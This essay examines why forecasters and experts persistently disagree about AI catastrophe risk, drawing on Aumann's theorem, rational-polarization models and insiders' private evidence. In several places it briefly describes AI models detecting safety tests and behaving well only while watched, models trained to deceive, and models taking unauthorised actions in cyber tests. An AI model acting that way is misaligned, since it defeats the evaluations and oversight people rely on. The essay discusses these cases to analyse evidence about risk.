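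People may keep disagreeing because they have aims other than being right. Cowen and Hanson report that many academics told them that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or destroy their identity. A safety researcher or a proudly sceptical forecaster might well feel the same. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that motives unrelated to the truth may have kept the groups from agreeing, but the evidence for this is indirect.

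### What the tournament's organisers concluded

Writing in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger and colleagues say that the lack of movement in 2022 would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, the ideal reasoners that the theorem describes. They find it less puzzling if the participants were "boundedly rational", with limited time and mental capacity, and were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. On this account, people can look for such evidence more freely when a question is about the distant future, because they are less likely to be embarrassed by what happens. Karger and colleagues point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones, and that they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

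This pattern fits the explanation, but it also fits a more innocent one. A person who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s will give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. She may overestimate other people's worry because she finds the arguments strong and expects others to as well. The pattern also doesn't show whether optimists looked for confirmation. An optimist who did might have kept giving the same low number he would have given after weighing everything fairly.

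Limited mental capacity can't explain the disagreement alone. *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (Hanson, 2003) considers people who would like to be ideal reasoners but can't do all the calculations. Those who meet some simple tests of consistency can knowingly disagree about a subject only if they also disagree about how large someone's errors are on average. So a pessimist who says they disagree because the subject is too hard for anyone to work out fully must also think that the optimist misjudges his own average error, or that he thinks she misjudges hers. That makes the search for confirmation the more important part of Karger and colleagues' explanation.

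### Four diagnoses

There are at least four possible reasons why the two sides didn't converge, and each predicts something different.

| Diagnosis | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| One side is reasoning badly | Only that side discounts good evidence, and its forecasts keep drifting in a predictable direction as events occur |
| Both sides are reasoning badly | Each side discounts the other's experts, and events often surprise both |
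| They have different but equally reasonable priors | The gap survives full discussion, each side can predict how the other will react to news, and evidence they read alike changes both sides' odds by the same factor |
| They communicated too little | The gap shrinks as they talk more |

Too little communication is a poor explanation for the disagreement if it means too little talk. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that ideal reasoners with a shared prior need surprisingly little conversation to come close to agreement, however much each of them knows. In Cowen and Hanson's summary, after exchanging about a thousand bits they have less than a 10% chance of still being more than ten percentage points apart. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of plain text, and these participants wrote to one another for eight weeks.

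Tom worked out everything Maya must have seen from her number alone, but real people can't do that. They have to explain their reasons, some of which may be hard to put into words or depend on confidential information. In that form the diagnosis could still be right, and if it is, we should expect little progress from more hours of the same discussion.

It is harder to test whether the priors differ reasonably. Several pessimists lowered their estimates because politicians had begun to pay attention to AI. A drop from 25% to 20% cuts the odds by a quarter, so an optimist at 0.10% who interpreted the news in the same way would have dropped to about 0.075%. The optimists' median rose slightly instead, but their mean fell, and a sample of 11 people is too small to reveal such a tiny change. Some philosophers would deny that the priors could differ reasonably, whatever the data showed, because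 they accept what Lederman calls the Uniqueness Thesis, that a given body of evidence makes at most one attitude to a claim fully rational.

No result so far shows that only one side reasoned badly. There is more evidence that both sides reasoned imperfectly, since each was influenced mainly by its own experts, and AI's progress surprised both superforecasters and domain experts. I think the most likely explanation is that people began with different outlooks and then trusted their own camp more than they could justify. Even if they had reasoned well, they might still have disagreed or even moved further apart, as some models of rational polarization allow.

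### Why neither a gap nor an agreement shows who is right

Aumann's theorem implies only that two people's probabilities should be equal. If one person says 20% and the other says 0.12%, the gap doesn't show which of them has made a mistake, or whether both have.

Knowing who moved less doesn't help identify who is reasoning badly, either. Maya was right to stay at 1/3 because she knew everything Tom knew about the number, and more. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) describe dialogues in which an expert repeats one number while the other person's credence keeps changing before settling on it. An outsider who saw only the numbers could not tell this expert from someone who refuses to listen. So the optimists in the second study may have barely moved because they knew more or because they were obstinate, and the pessimists may have moved slightly more because they were open-minded or because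 their case was weak.

Even if the experts agreed, their shared estimate could be wrong. Suppose Maya and Tom each toss a coin in private and want to know whether the two coins match. Each sees only their own coin, so both say 50%. They would learn nothing by repeating that number, but they could settle the question by telling each other how their coins landed. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that ideal reasoners rarely agree on a different number from the one their combined evidence supports. But even ideal reasoners will agree on a bad answer if they share a bad prior or if their evidence misleads them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the question of when an agreed estimate is approximately correct as open.

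Real people can also agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. If the optimists and pessimists had all settled on a 5% risk, an onlooker would still have needed to find out whether they had learned from one another or just grown tired of arguing.

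## How careful reasoners can end up in opposite camps

Philosophers and psychologists have built several models in which two people see the same evidence and move further apart without either of them reasoning badly. In this process, called rational polarization, each person responds properly to her evidence, or as properly as someone with limited time and memory can. Each model describes a different way careful people might have become pessimists or optimists about AI.

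### Different beliefs about what the evidence means

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. Both see a test result showing high cholesterol, and each becomes more confident in his own diagnosis. Suppose high cholesterol points to the first disease when blood sugar is low and to the second when it is high. Then both doctors are responding correctly to the test if the one who favors the first disease expects low blood sugar and the other expects high.

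The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose Nora and Sam each think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and then learn that it has passed its safety tests. They agree about how often a system would pass in each of four situations.

| | Safe system passes | Dangerous system passes |
|---|---|---|
| If the tests are sound | 90% | 20% |
| If the tests can be fooled | 60% | 90% |

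The last row applies if a dangerous system can recognise a test and behave perfectly until it ends, while a safe system doesn't adjust its behaviour for the test and sometimes fails by accident.

Nora is 90% sure that the tests are sound. She therefore expects a safe system to pass with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87, and a dangerous one with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27. After the pass, her credence that the system is dangerous is

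(0.1 × 0.27) / (0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.87) ≈ 3.3%.

Sam is only 10% sure that the tests are sound. The two probabilities are 0.63 and 0.83 for him, so his credence rises to about 12.8%. With these figures, anyone less than 30% sure that the tests are sound should find a pass worrying.

Jern and colleagues worked out when the same evidence can move two people's opinions in opposite directions. If the evidence depends only on the disputed claim, and the two people agree about how, their opinions must move in the same direction. Their opinions can move in opposite directions if they also disagree about something else that affects the evidence, such as whether the tests are sound. When the researchers chose the probabilities at random for such situations, opinions moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials, so the effect doesn't require a rare coincidence. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a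 Bayesian Setting* reports that ideally rational people can polarize even when they share an endless stream of evidence.

In a 1991 experiment by Plous, which Jern and colleagues discuss, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that had been safely contained. Each group became more certain of its view of nuclear power's safety. Both reactions could be reasonable, because a supporter who thinks breakdowns are inevitable learns that containment works, while an opponent who thinks a safe plant would not break down learns that this one was unsafe. Hinton and LeCun's opposite readings of the Hugging Face attack may have a similar explanation.

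Jern and colleagues don't claim that Plous's participants reasoned like this. To find out whether people ever do, they showed 417 people a chart of how common four diseases were, followed by two contradictory test results. In one version, one result named a common disease and the other a rare one, so people had good reason to dismiss the second and become more confident in their first diagnosis. When the researchers first asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control version. But without that question, the most common response was to become less confident. The researchers call these results "qualified support" for their account.

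If this model explains reactions to AI news, people who react to an incident in opposite ways should also disagree about some background question, such as whether safety tests work, and people who agree about that question should react alike. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study offers little support for this, since most participants said the events on its list would barely change their estimates.

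### Closer scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

A person's existing opinion can also affect how hard she looks for mistakes. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* discusses experiments in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed set of studies on whether it deters murder. Both groups tended to become more confident. They had examined the studies they disliked more closely and had often found real flaws in them.

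People also look harder for other explanations of facts that conflict with their beliefs. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than a neighbouring state without it. Someone who believes in deterrence already has an explanation and stops there. Someone who doubts it may look further and notice, say, that the first state is richer. Kelly thinks that knowing of this plausible rival explanation should lead the doubter to treat the murder figures as weaker evidence for deterrence.

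Suppose a pessimist and an optimist read the same twenty studies of AI risk. Ten suggest danger and ten suggest safety, and five in each group have a serious flaw. A close reading finds four of the five flaws, and a casual reading finds one. The pessimist reads the reassuring studies closely and the alarming ones casually, so she keeps nine alarming studies and six reassuring ones. The optimist does the opposite and keeps six alarming studies and nine reassuring ones. Both have rejected only flawed studies. But if each alarming study they keep multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5 and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5, the pessimist's odds rise by a factor of about 3.4 and the optimist's fall by the same factor.

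It seems wrong for people's conclusions to depend on which opinion they happened to form first. Kelly replies that the two readers end up with different evidence, so each may be reasonable in following her own. They still share the data, which he calls evidence in the narrow sense. But evidence in the broad sense includes everything a person is aware of that affects what she should believe, such as the flaws and rival explanations she has found, and the pessimist and the optimist have found different ones.

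On Kelly's account, the gap should shrink if the pessimist and the optimist exchange their lists of flaws, because each would have to discard several studies that favour her own side. The participants in the 2023 study had eight weeks to do this, and their estimates barely converged. Perhaps they already knew each other's criticisms, or didn't accept them. Either way, unequal scrutiny may have helped form their opinions, but it doesn't easily explain why those opinions survived so much discussion.

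### Limited memory

Most people who have followed the AI debate for years remember only a few of the arguments they have heard. In *Rational social and political polarization*, Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018) simulated groups of 50 people discussing a yes-or-no question with 500 possible reasons, each with its own strength. At each step, one randomly chosen person told everyone else one of her reasons. Each person always believed the answer supported by the reasons she remembered.

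When everyone could remember everything, all 50 people eventually held the same reasons and the same opinion, though this took about 61,000 steps on average. In other versions, each person could remember only seven reasons. Groups whose members forgot reasons at random still came to agree, after about 3,600 steps. But groups tended to split into opposing camps when their members first forgot reasons against their own view, beginning with the weakest.

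Suppose one member of such a group remembers four reasons to think AI is dangerous, with strengths 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and three reasons to think it is safe, with strengths 1.5, 1 and 0.9. The totals are 4.0 and 3.4, so she leans slightly toward danger. She then hears another reason for danger, with strength 0.3, and has to forget one of her reasons. She drops the weakest reason for safety, even though at 0.9 it is three times as strong as the new one. The totals become 4.3 and 2.5, and her lean triples from 0.6 to 1.8. If this continues, she will eventually remember only reasons for danger. After that, a new reason for safety will change her mind only if it outweighs all of them together.

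Singer and colleagues argue that it is rational for people with limited memory to keep reasons that are consistent and to favour the stronger ones. Singer told Penn Today, in *Polarization can happen even when rational people listen to each other*, that groups can polarize even if everyone sincerely takes in what the others say.

One difficulty for the model is that people can forget an argument and still remember how much it moved them. Someone who wrote down her credence after each discussion wouldn't need to recompute it from the seven reasons she happened to remember. The model therefore fits people who rebuild their opinion from the arguments they remember whenever somebody asks, and it applies less well to forecasters, who often keep written records.

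If selective forgetting explained why the camps disagree about AI, each side should remember its own case much better than the other's. McCluskey's account of the 2022 tournament fits this, since he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people still thought recent AI progress was hype. But at the end of the 2023 study, both groups listed mostly the same best arguments for each side. That counts somewhat against the model, although the lists were short and the participants had just spent weeks discussing the arguments.

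### Distrust of people who disagree

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) shows that a community can split even if its members remember everything and share all their results. In its model, researchers choose between action A, which they all know succeeds half the time, and action B, which could be slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher takes whichever action they currently think is better and tells everyone the results. B is in fact better, and if the researchers all trusted one another's results, we would expect most of them to find this out.

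Instead, each researcher treats a result as less certain the further its author's opinion is from her own. Those who come to doubt B stop trying it, so they produce no new evidence about it. Only those who believe in B still test it, and the doubters give their results little weight. The community can stay divided indefinitely, and its beliefs are typically less accurate as a result.

O'Connor and Weatherall compare this with the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which doctors disagree about whether the tick-borne infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and whether long courses help. Both sides read the same articles and want to help patients. But many mainstream doctors regard those who prescribe long courses as quacks, and the prescribers suspect mainstream researchers of serving industry.

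The parallel with AI is fairly close. Someone who thinks a takeover is science fiction is unlikely to spend years studying how it might happen, so most of the research comes from people who already worry about it. The optimist can then discount their findings because they were already worried. In the 2023 study, the optimists said that other superforecasters could sway them, but they mostly said that alignment researchers could not.

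O'Connor and Weatherall argue that an individual can justifiably trust people less for disagreeing with her, since scientists have to judge whose work is reliable, but they don't claim that doing so is rational. Elga recommends something similar in his reply about Ann and Beth, who disagree about too many related questions to be peers. If everyone follows that advice, each person learns mainly from those who already share her outlook. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to people who hold several beliefs and consider all of them when deciding whom to trust. A pessimist might then distrust an optimist's research on AI partly because they disagree about something else.

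The optimists' answers fit this model, but the optimists may also have trusted superforecasters because of their forecasting record. A better test would show everyone the same finding and credentials, and vary only what the researcher believes about AI risk. If people trusted the finding less when the researcher disagreed with them, the disagreement would be causing the distrust.

### Evidence that is hard to interpret

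Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that most such models leave out the important fact that people can often predict how their own opinions will change. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between graduate school at Harvard and at Oxford. He had no opinion on a certain technical dispute in philosophy, but he knew which side was popular at each university, so he could guess which view he would adopt at each. A student choosing between a fellowship in AI safety and a job at a company that builds AI can probably make a similar guess about how likely she will later think a catastrophe is.

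A standard Bayesian, who revises her credences by the usual rules of probability, can't expect her credence to move in a particular direction. Her credence now must equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is. In symbols,

P(q) = E[P̃(q)],

where P(q) is her present credence in a claim q, P̃(q) is her credence after the evidence comes in, and E stands for the weighted average.

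Sam's credence in danger rose to 12.8% when the system passed its tests. If it had failed, his credence would have fallen to about 4.9%, since he thinks a dangerous system is more likely to pass. Before the test, he gave a pass a 65% probability, so his expected credence afterward was 0.65 × 12.8% + 0.35 × 4.9% = 10%, the same as his starting credence. Someone who already knew the result could have predicted that Nora and Sam would move apart, but neither could have predicted which way their own credence would move.

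Dorst argues that this restriction disappears when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person can't be sure how she ought to respond to it. In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether the blanks in a string of letters can be filled in to make an English word, as "P?A?ET" can become "planet". A fair coin decided whether she sees a string with a solution (heads) or one without (tails). If she finds a word, she knows the coin landed heads, but if she doesn't, there may be no word or she may have missed it.

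A string with a solution may contain subtle hints that make it look like a word. Dorst supposes that Haley should respond to these hints even though she can't be sure whether they are there. The table shows what her credence in heads should be on the standard account and on his.

| What happens | Probability | Standard Bayesian | Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 100% | 100% |
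| There is a word, but she misses it | 1/4 | 33% | 67% |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

Dorst's version is never less accurate than the standard one and is more accurate when Haley misses a word. Yet she can expect her credence in heads to rise, on average, from 50% to about 58%, because evidence for heads is easier to recognise than evidence for tails.

Dorst tested this with volunteers who each saw evidence about four coin flips. "Headsers", like Haley, saw a string with a solution when the coin landed heads, and "Tailsers" saw one when it landed tails. Afterwards, Headsers were on average 57.7% confident that a coin had landed heads, and Tailsers were 36.3% confident. Other volunteers saw a marble drawn from one of two urns. This evidence was also strong for one result of the flip and weak for the other, but it was easy to interpret. Headsers and Tailsers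 moved apart significantly more with the word puzzles than with the marbles, which suggests that ambiguity matters and not just a difference in strength. The experiment doesn't show that the volunteers could have predicted their own drift, or that their responses were rational.

Haley is now only 50% confident that most of the coins landed heads, but she can predict that seeing enough of these puzzles will make her almost certain of it. Dorst has to weaken his standard of rationality to allow this. Each puzzle should improve her accuracy about the coins, but at the start she expects her final opinion on whether most landed heads to be less accurate than her present one. He accepts that some readers will refuse to call such a sequence rational.

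### Is Dorst's drift really rational?

Critics object that the ambiguity disappears once we say exactly what Haley observes. If a string strikes her as word-like, that impression is evidence, however vague, and she should already have a view about how often it accompanies a real word. Once she takes this into account, her average credence returns to 50%. On this view, people drift predictably only because they approximate or make mistakes, and they should try to correct for it. Dorst replies that this assumes Haley can always tell what impression she had. He compares her to a humble person, who may not be sure that she is humble.

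Another objection is that someone could profit, on average, by betting against Haley. Suppose she will always sell a bet at a price that matches her credence. Before the puzzle, a buyer pays her 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads. After it, he buys a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails, at an average price of about 42 cents. He has paid about 92 cents on average for two tickets that together always pay $1. Dorst proves that nobody can guarantee a profit from a single puzzle, and the buyer loses about 17 cents whenever there is no word, but he still gains about 8 cents per puzzle on average.

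The trouble seems to come from what Haley can know about her own mind. In Dorst's simple model, a credence of 67% is right only when there is a word she has missed. So if she knew that her credence was 67% and that this was the right response, she could conclude that there was a word. Dorst says she can know her credence and still doubt that it is the right one. People who find that plausible have a reason to accept his account, and those who don't will probably see the drift as an error, though perhaps one nobody can entirely avoid.

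For AI, the account suggests that training in AI safety makes people better at noticing signs of danger, while engineering experience makes them better at noticing fixable faults. Both groups become better judges of some evidence, but their overall opinions drift apart. Dorst expects such people to agree roughly about individual cases when they discuss them and to disagree mainly about the general conclusion. Hinton and LeCun don't fit this prediction well, since they disagree even about what the Hugging Face attack showed, but two people are not much of a test. Researchers could test the prediction by asking both camps to rate a long list of incidents one at a time.

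### Forming camps and staying in them

In both the 2022 tournament and the 2023 project, the two groups' views stayed apart but didn't move further apart. These models of how views diverge might therefore explain why the groups disagreed so much before the studies began, but they don't explain most of what happened during them. Distrust is a partial exception, because it can also keep an existing gap from closing.

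Experts may not have polarized much even in the past, because selective recruitment into a profession or a study can create opposing camps without anyone changing their mind. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people from before they chose a career or a side, and record both what they read and how their estimates changed.

### What a participant should conclude

Suppose a pessimist learns that if she had trained elsewhere, she might have reasoned just as carefully and become an optimist. Dorst concludes that people in this position can keep their beliefs without thinking that those who disagree are foolish or irrational. Kelly thinks that someone who doesn't know her opinions have skewed her evidence can reasonably follow it, but that once she finds out, she should become less confident in any belief the skew has probably favored.

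Kelly's advice seems right for unequal scrutiny, and the twenty studies show how it works. The pessimist kept nine alarming studies and six reassuring ones. If she realises how unevenly she scrutinised them, she can work out that she missed flaws in about four of the nine and one of the six. That leaves five sound studies on each side, so she should return to the credence she had before she read any of them, even though she can't say which ones are flawed. An optimist who scrutinised the alarming studies more closely should likewise return to his earlier credence. They would still disagree as they did at the start, but neither could use the twenty studies to justify a more extreme view.

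Real people rarely know how unevenly they read the evidence, so they can only guess how much to correct for it. They can make a better guess by rereading their own side's evidence as critically as they would read an opponent's, or by asking an opponent to critique it.

People who learn that a different education could have changed their minds have more reason to revise their views in some cases than in others. Sam may doubt safety tests only because his training introduced him to systems that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards. If those cases are real, they are evidence that tests can be misleading, however he learned of them. But Nora's training may have included cases Sam has never heard of, in which tests caught problems. They should ask each other about these cases before he relies on his 12.8% or she relies on her 3.3%.

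## Evidence that one side has and cannot share

Nora and Sam can compare what their training taught them only if each can describe it to the other. The philosopher Richard Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, gives an example in which evidence is easy to share. Early hears a forecast of rain on the six o'clock news and goes to bed. Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of a dry day. The next morning they disagree, and both are reasonable until Late mentions the second forecast. An employee of an AI company may, like Late, have evidence that others lack, but be unable to share it. She may then be right to keep her view, and everyone else has to decide how much weight to give her unexplained confidence.

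### Secrets, skills and long arguments

Some reasons stay private because contracts or security rules forbid people from revealing them. A worried employee may have seen an unreleased model fail a safety test, or may know that it gives good advice on making a pathogen. An unworried employee may know about safeguards that would stop working if attackers read about them, or about customers who tried to give the model important work and gave up.

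Other reasons come from skills that people can't put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and pointed out that we can recognise a familiar face without being able to say how. A researcher who has trained language models for years may sense that one of them is behaving well only because it has detected that it is being tested. A superforecaster may have a similar feel for base rates (how often events of a given kind happen) and sense that a dramatic scenario is of a kind that rarely comes true.

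Outsiders can still test a skill that nobody can explain. Suppose the researcher reads 40 conversations, each chosen by coin toss to come from either an honest model or one trained to deceive. If she sorts at least 30 correctly, she probably has a real skill, because guessing would produce that score only about once in a thousand attempts. Superforecasters have already passed a comparable test on short-term questions. Passing either test would not show that the skill extends to judging the risk of an AI takeover.

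Finally, some arguments are too long for the time available. A pessimist's case may rest on dozens of objections and replies from years of debate, and an engineer may be calm because of many details about why factories, power grids and offices change slowly. A legislator with half an hour will hear a summary of either, probably without the reply to the objection he would have raised. But length is probably not the main obstacle for people willing to study. The optimists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study typically spent 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their views.

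### Van Inwagen's insight and Feldman's reply

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen believes that we can't have free will if earlier events fix everything we do. David Lewis, a philosopher he admired, disagreed despite understanding every argument van Inwagen could offer. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?*, van Inwagen says his "best guess" is that he has an insight that Lewis lacks and he can't communicate. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis* describes van Inwagen's paper as the first in the modern philosophical debate about disagreement.

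Van Inwagen is confident only that *something* justifies his opinions, because otherwise he would have to give up nearly all his philosophical ones and most of his political ones. This is a weak reason, since a conclusion can be unwelcome and still be true. But people on both sides of the AI dispute often claim the kind of insight he guesses he has, one they cannot share. A pessimist might say that anyone who had worked with these systems would be afraid, and an engineer might say that anyone who had built a real product would not be.

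Feldman replies that an insight gives you no advantage once you learn that the other person has one too. Suppose you and a friend with equally good eyesight look out at a university lawn. You seem to see the dean standing there, and your friend sees nobody. You can't share your visual experience, but once you have told each other what you see, you both know that one of you is mistaken and neither knows which. Feldman thinks you should both suspend judgement, because you have no reason to prefer your own experience except that it is yours.

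Van Inwagen's paper partly supports this reply. He criticises people who accuse religious believers of lacking evidence but don't apply the same standard to their own politics. He argues that if evidence can include an insight that can't be communicated, nobody can be sure that the believers don't have one. By the same reasoning, a pessimist who relies on her feel for models can't object when a forecaster relies on his feel for base rates. Van Inwagen still thinks that one of two such people could be justified, whereas Feldman thinks neither is justified without some reason to think their own insight is the better one.

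A defender of van Inwagen could borrow Kelly's argument about reasoning and say that one person may really see what the other misses, just as the dean may really be there. This helps the pessimist only if she has a sign that she is the one who sees clearly. A good score on the 40 conversations would be such a sign. Feldman's reply gives her no reason to ignore that score, because his reply applies only when the two insights seem equally good.

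### Evidence that evidence exists

Feldman also relies on the principle that evidence of evidence for a claim is itself evidence for the claim, which onlookers can apply to private evidence. For example, suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. The company gives it a secret test, which a dangerous model fails 80% of the time and a safe one 20% of the time. The onlooker can't see the result, but an employee who has seen it says the model failed. Employees report such results correctly 80% of the time, whether the model passed or failed.

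If the model is dangerous, the chance that she reports a failure is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it is safe, the chance is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The onlooker's credence that it is dangerous should therefore rise to

(0.1 × 0.68) / (0.1 × 0.68 + 0.9 × 0.32) ≈ 19%.

The table shows what he should think in other cases, if employees make their mistakes independently.

| What the onlooker learns | Credence that the model is dangerous |
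|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| One employee says it failed | 19% |
| Two employees say it failed | 27% |
| One says it failed and another says it passed | 10% |
| He sees for himself that it failed | 31% |

When two equally reliable employees contradict each other, their reports cancel out, much as Feldman says insights do. When employees agree, each new report adds less than the last, and even a thousand could not raise the onlooker's estimate above 31%, because they would all be about the same result.

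*What is Evidence?* describes rational beliefs as contagious among honest people who trust one another, and treats it as suspicious when someone claims private reasons that can't be passed on. In this example, other people come to share the employee's belief without learning her reasons. The suspicion seems fair when someone claims that a private reason should affect her own belief but nobody else's.

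The onlooker also needs to know how the employee chose which result to mention. If the company runs 20 independent tests of this kind, even a safe model has about a 99% chance of failing at least one. A report that the model failed "a test" would then leave his credence almost unchanged at 10%. A calm employee's report that the model passed a test would be just as uninformative.

### What insiders' conduct shows

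In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They warn that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, but don't mention extinction or give a probability.

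thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praises the wording because it allows people to sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. That probably attracted more signatures, but it makes each one weaker evidence of catastrophe. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, as The Decoder reports. Signing was also fairly safe for many employees, because OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

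thezvi concludes that many employees expect automated AI research to speed up soon and are terrified of what will follow. The letter is decent evidence that they expect a speed-up, since they can watch AI research from the inside. But signatures like Sawyer's don't show that they are terrified.

A company that pauses its own work loses time to its rivals, so a pause is harder to dismiss than a signed statement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models in cyber tests. Outsiders can infer that the incidents worried the companies, though both were reportedly still working on more powerful models. They can infer much less about the risk of catastrophe, because pessimists will stress that the models misbehaved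 and optimists will stress that the companies stopped to find out why.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that panellists in its LEAP survey also drew different lessons from Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected early government restrictions on AI releases saw it as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected later restrictions argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action.

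Resigning can also require a sacrifice, but a person may resign over things that outsiders already know. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives", as Nolan reports. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. This is private evidence about what insiders believe. Two Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed him up, and an employee wrote in the company's internal chat that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return* (2026). These accounts make it fairly clear that many people at Anthropic are afraid, but they don't establish whether that fear is justified.

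Other people who left have mostly cited public information. Bilal Chughtai recently resigned from Google DeepMind over AI agents that solved difficult mathematical problems and the Hugging Face attack, both of which are publicly known, according to Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*. NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, who left the same company in June, said it had been his "day job" to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone, so he may well have been worried before he saw anything confidential. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February to write and study poetry, warning that the "world is in peril", according to Financial Express' *I resigned from Anthropic* (2026), but his warning is too vague to show what he had seen.

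An insider's change of mind is more informative than a long-held worry, because a company's tendency to hire worried people can't explain why someone who already works there starts to worry. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote in September that "for the first time" he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). But he was "honestly not sure", and public events that summer could have unsettled him as much as anything he saw at work.

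The fact that most AI researchers stay in their jobs is weak evidence of how dangerous they think their work is, though an optimist might argue that they would stop if they were really afraid. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff expect a less responsible rival to build AI if they don't, and a researcher who believes this would stay whether alarmed or calm.

### The insiders who are not alarmed

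Some insiders found Coxon's warning funny. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*, an Albanian account of a BBC report, describes people with experience at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind who doubted that AI would cause mass death. It reports that some reactions were as short as "Lol". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the fear was exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

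The weight we give these people's calm should depend on what they would have seen. If only one employee in five would hear about a failed test, the other four could truthfully say they knew of nothing alarming. Former employees don't see the newest models, and a data scientist at one company doesn't see another company's results. But if a calm person has seen everything that alarmed Coxon, the two reports should largely cancel out, as in the table.

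There may be no decisive secret. International Business Times reports that even Hubinger, who backed Coxon's warning, says present models pose a low risk. He worries about superintelligence that could arise if AI systems keep improving themselves. His private evidence therefore seems to concern how fast AI is improving, and his calmer colleagues could accept all of it and still reject his conclusion. Security experts, who are used to dealing with harmful software, have argued that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*).

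### Do people with private evidence agree with each other?

If insiders have strong private evidence, those who have seen it should agree with one another more than outsiders do, and their estimates should differ from everyone else's. According to Nolan, Marks says that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, which offers some support for this, since senior people presumably see more. But senior people at Anthropic include founders who set up the company partly because they were already worried about AI.

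Coxon's description of his two employers counts against the idea. He says Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well, while many at OpenAI have not taken them in. Both companies build some of the most advanced models, so their staff should have seen broadly similar evidence. If he is right about the difference, hiring and workplace culture probably explain much of it.

LEAP's panel includes experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, so it could in principle be used to test whether people in industry know something the others do not. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports the panel's 2026 risk forecasts for all experts together, so readers cannot tell whether these groups differ about catastrophe. The institute did compare computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals in pairs for the first three rounds, which covered AI's progress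 and its effects on science and society. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20, so there was little sign that people in industry had such knowledge.

This is a weak test of what AI companies know, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if all 20 had given higher estimates than everyone else in the industry group, the group's median would have been only at about the 69th percentile of the other 56 answers. A better study would ask employees to estimate the risk before and after gaining access to confidential results, and compare them with colleagues who never gained access. If private evidence matters, the estimates of those with access should change and converge.

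### From private to shared evidence

Companies can share some of their private evidence without publishing it. They can have outside auditors check particular claims, or let an embedded evaluator work inside the company and follow a model from training to release. The onlooker still has to take someone's word for what happened, but that person has fewer reasons to distort it. If an evaluator reports the secret test correctly 95% of the time rather than 80%, her report that the model failed should raise the onlooker's credence to 27%, as much as two ordinary employees' reports would.

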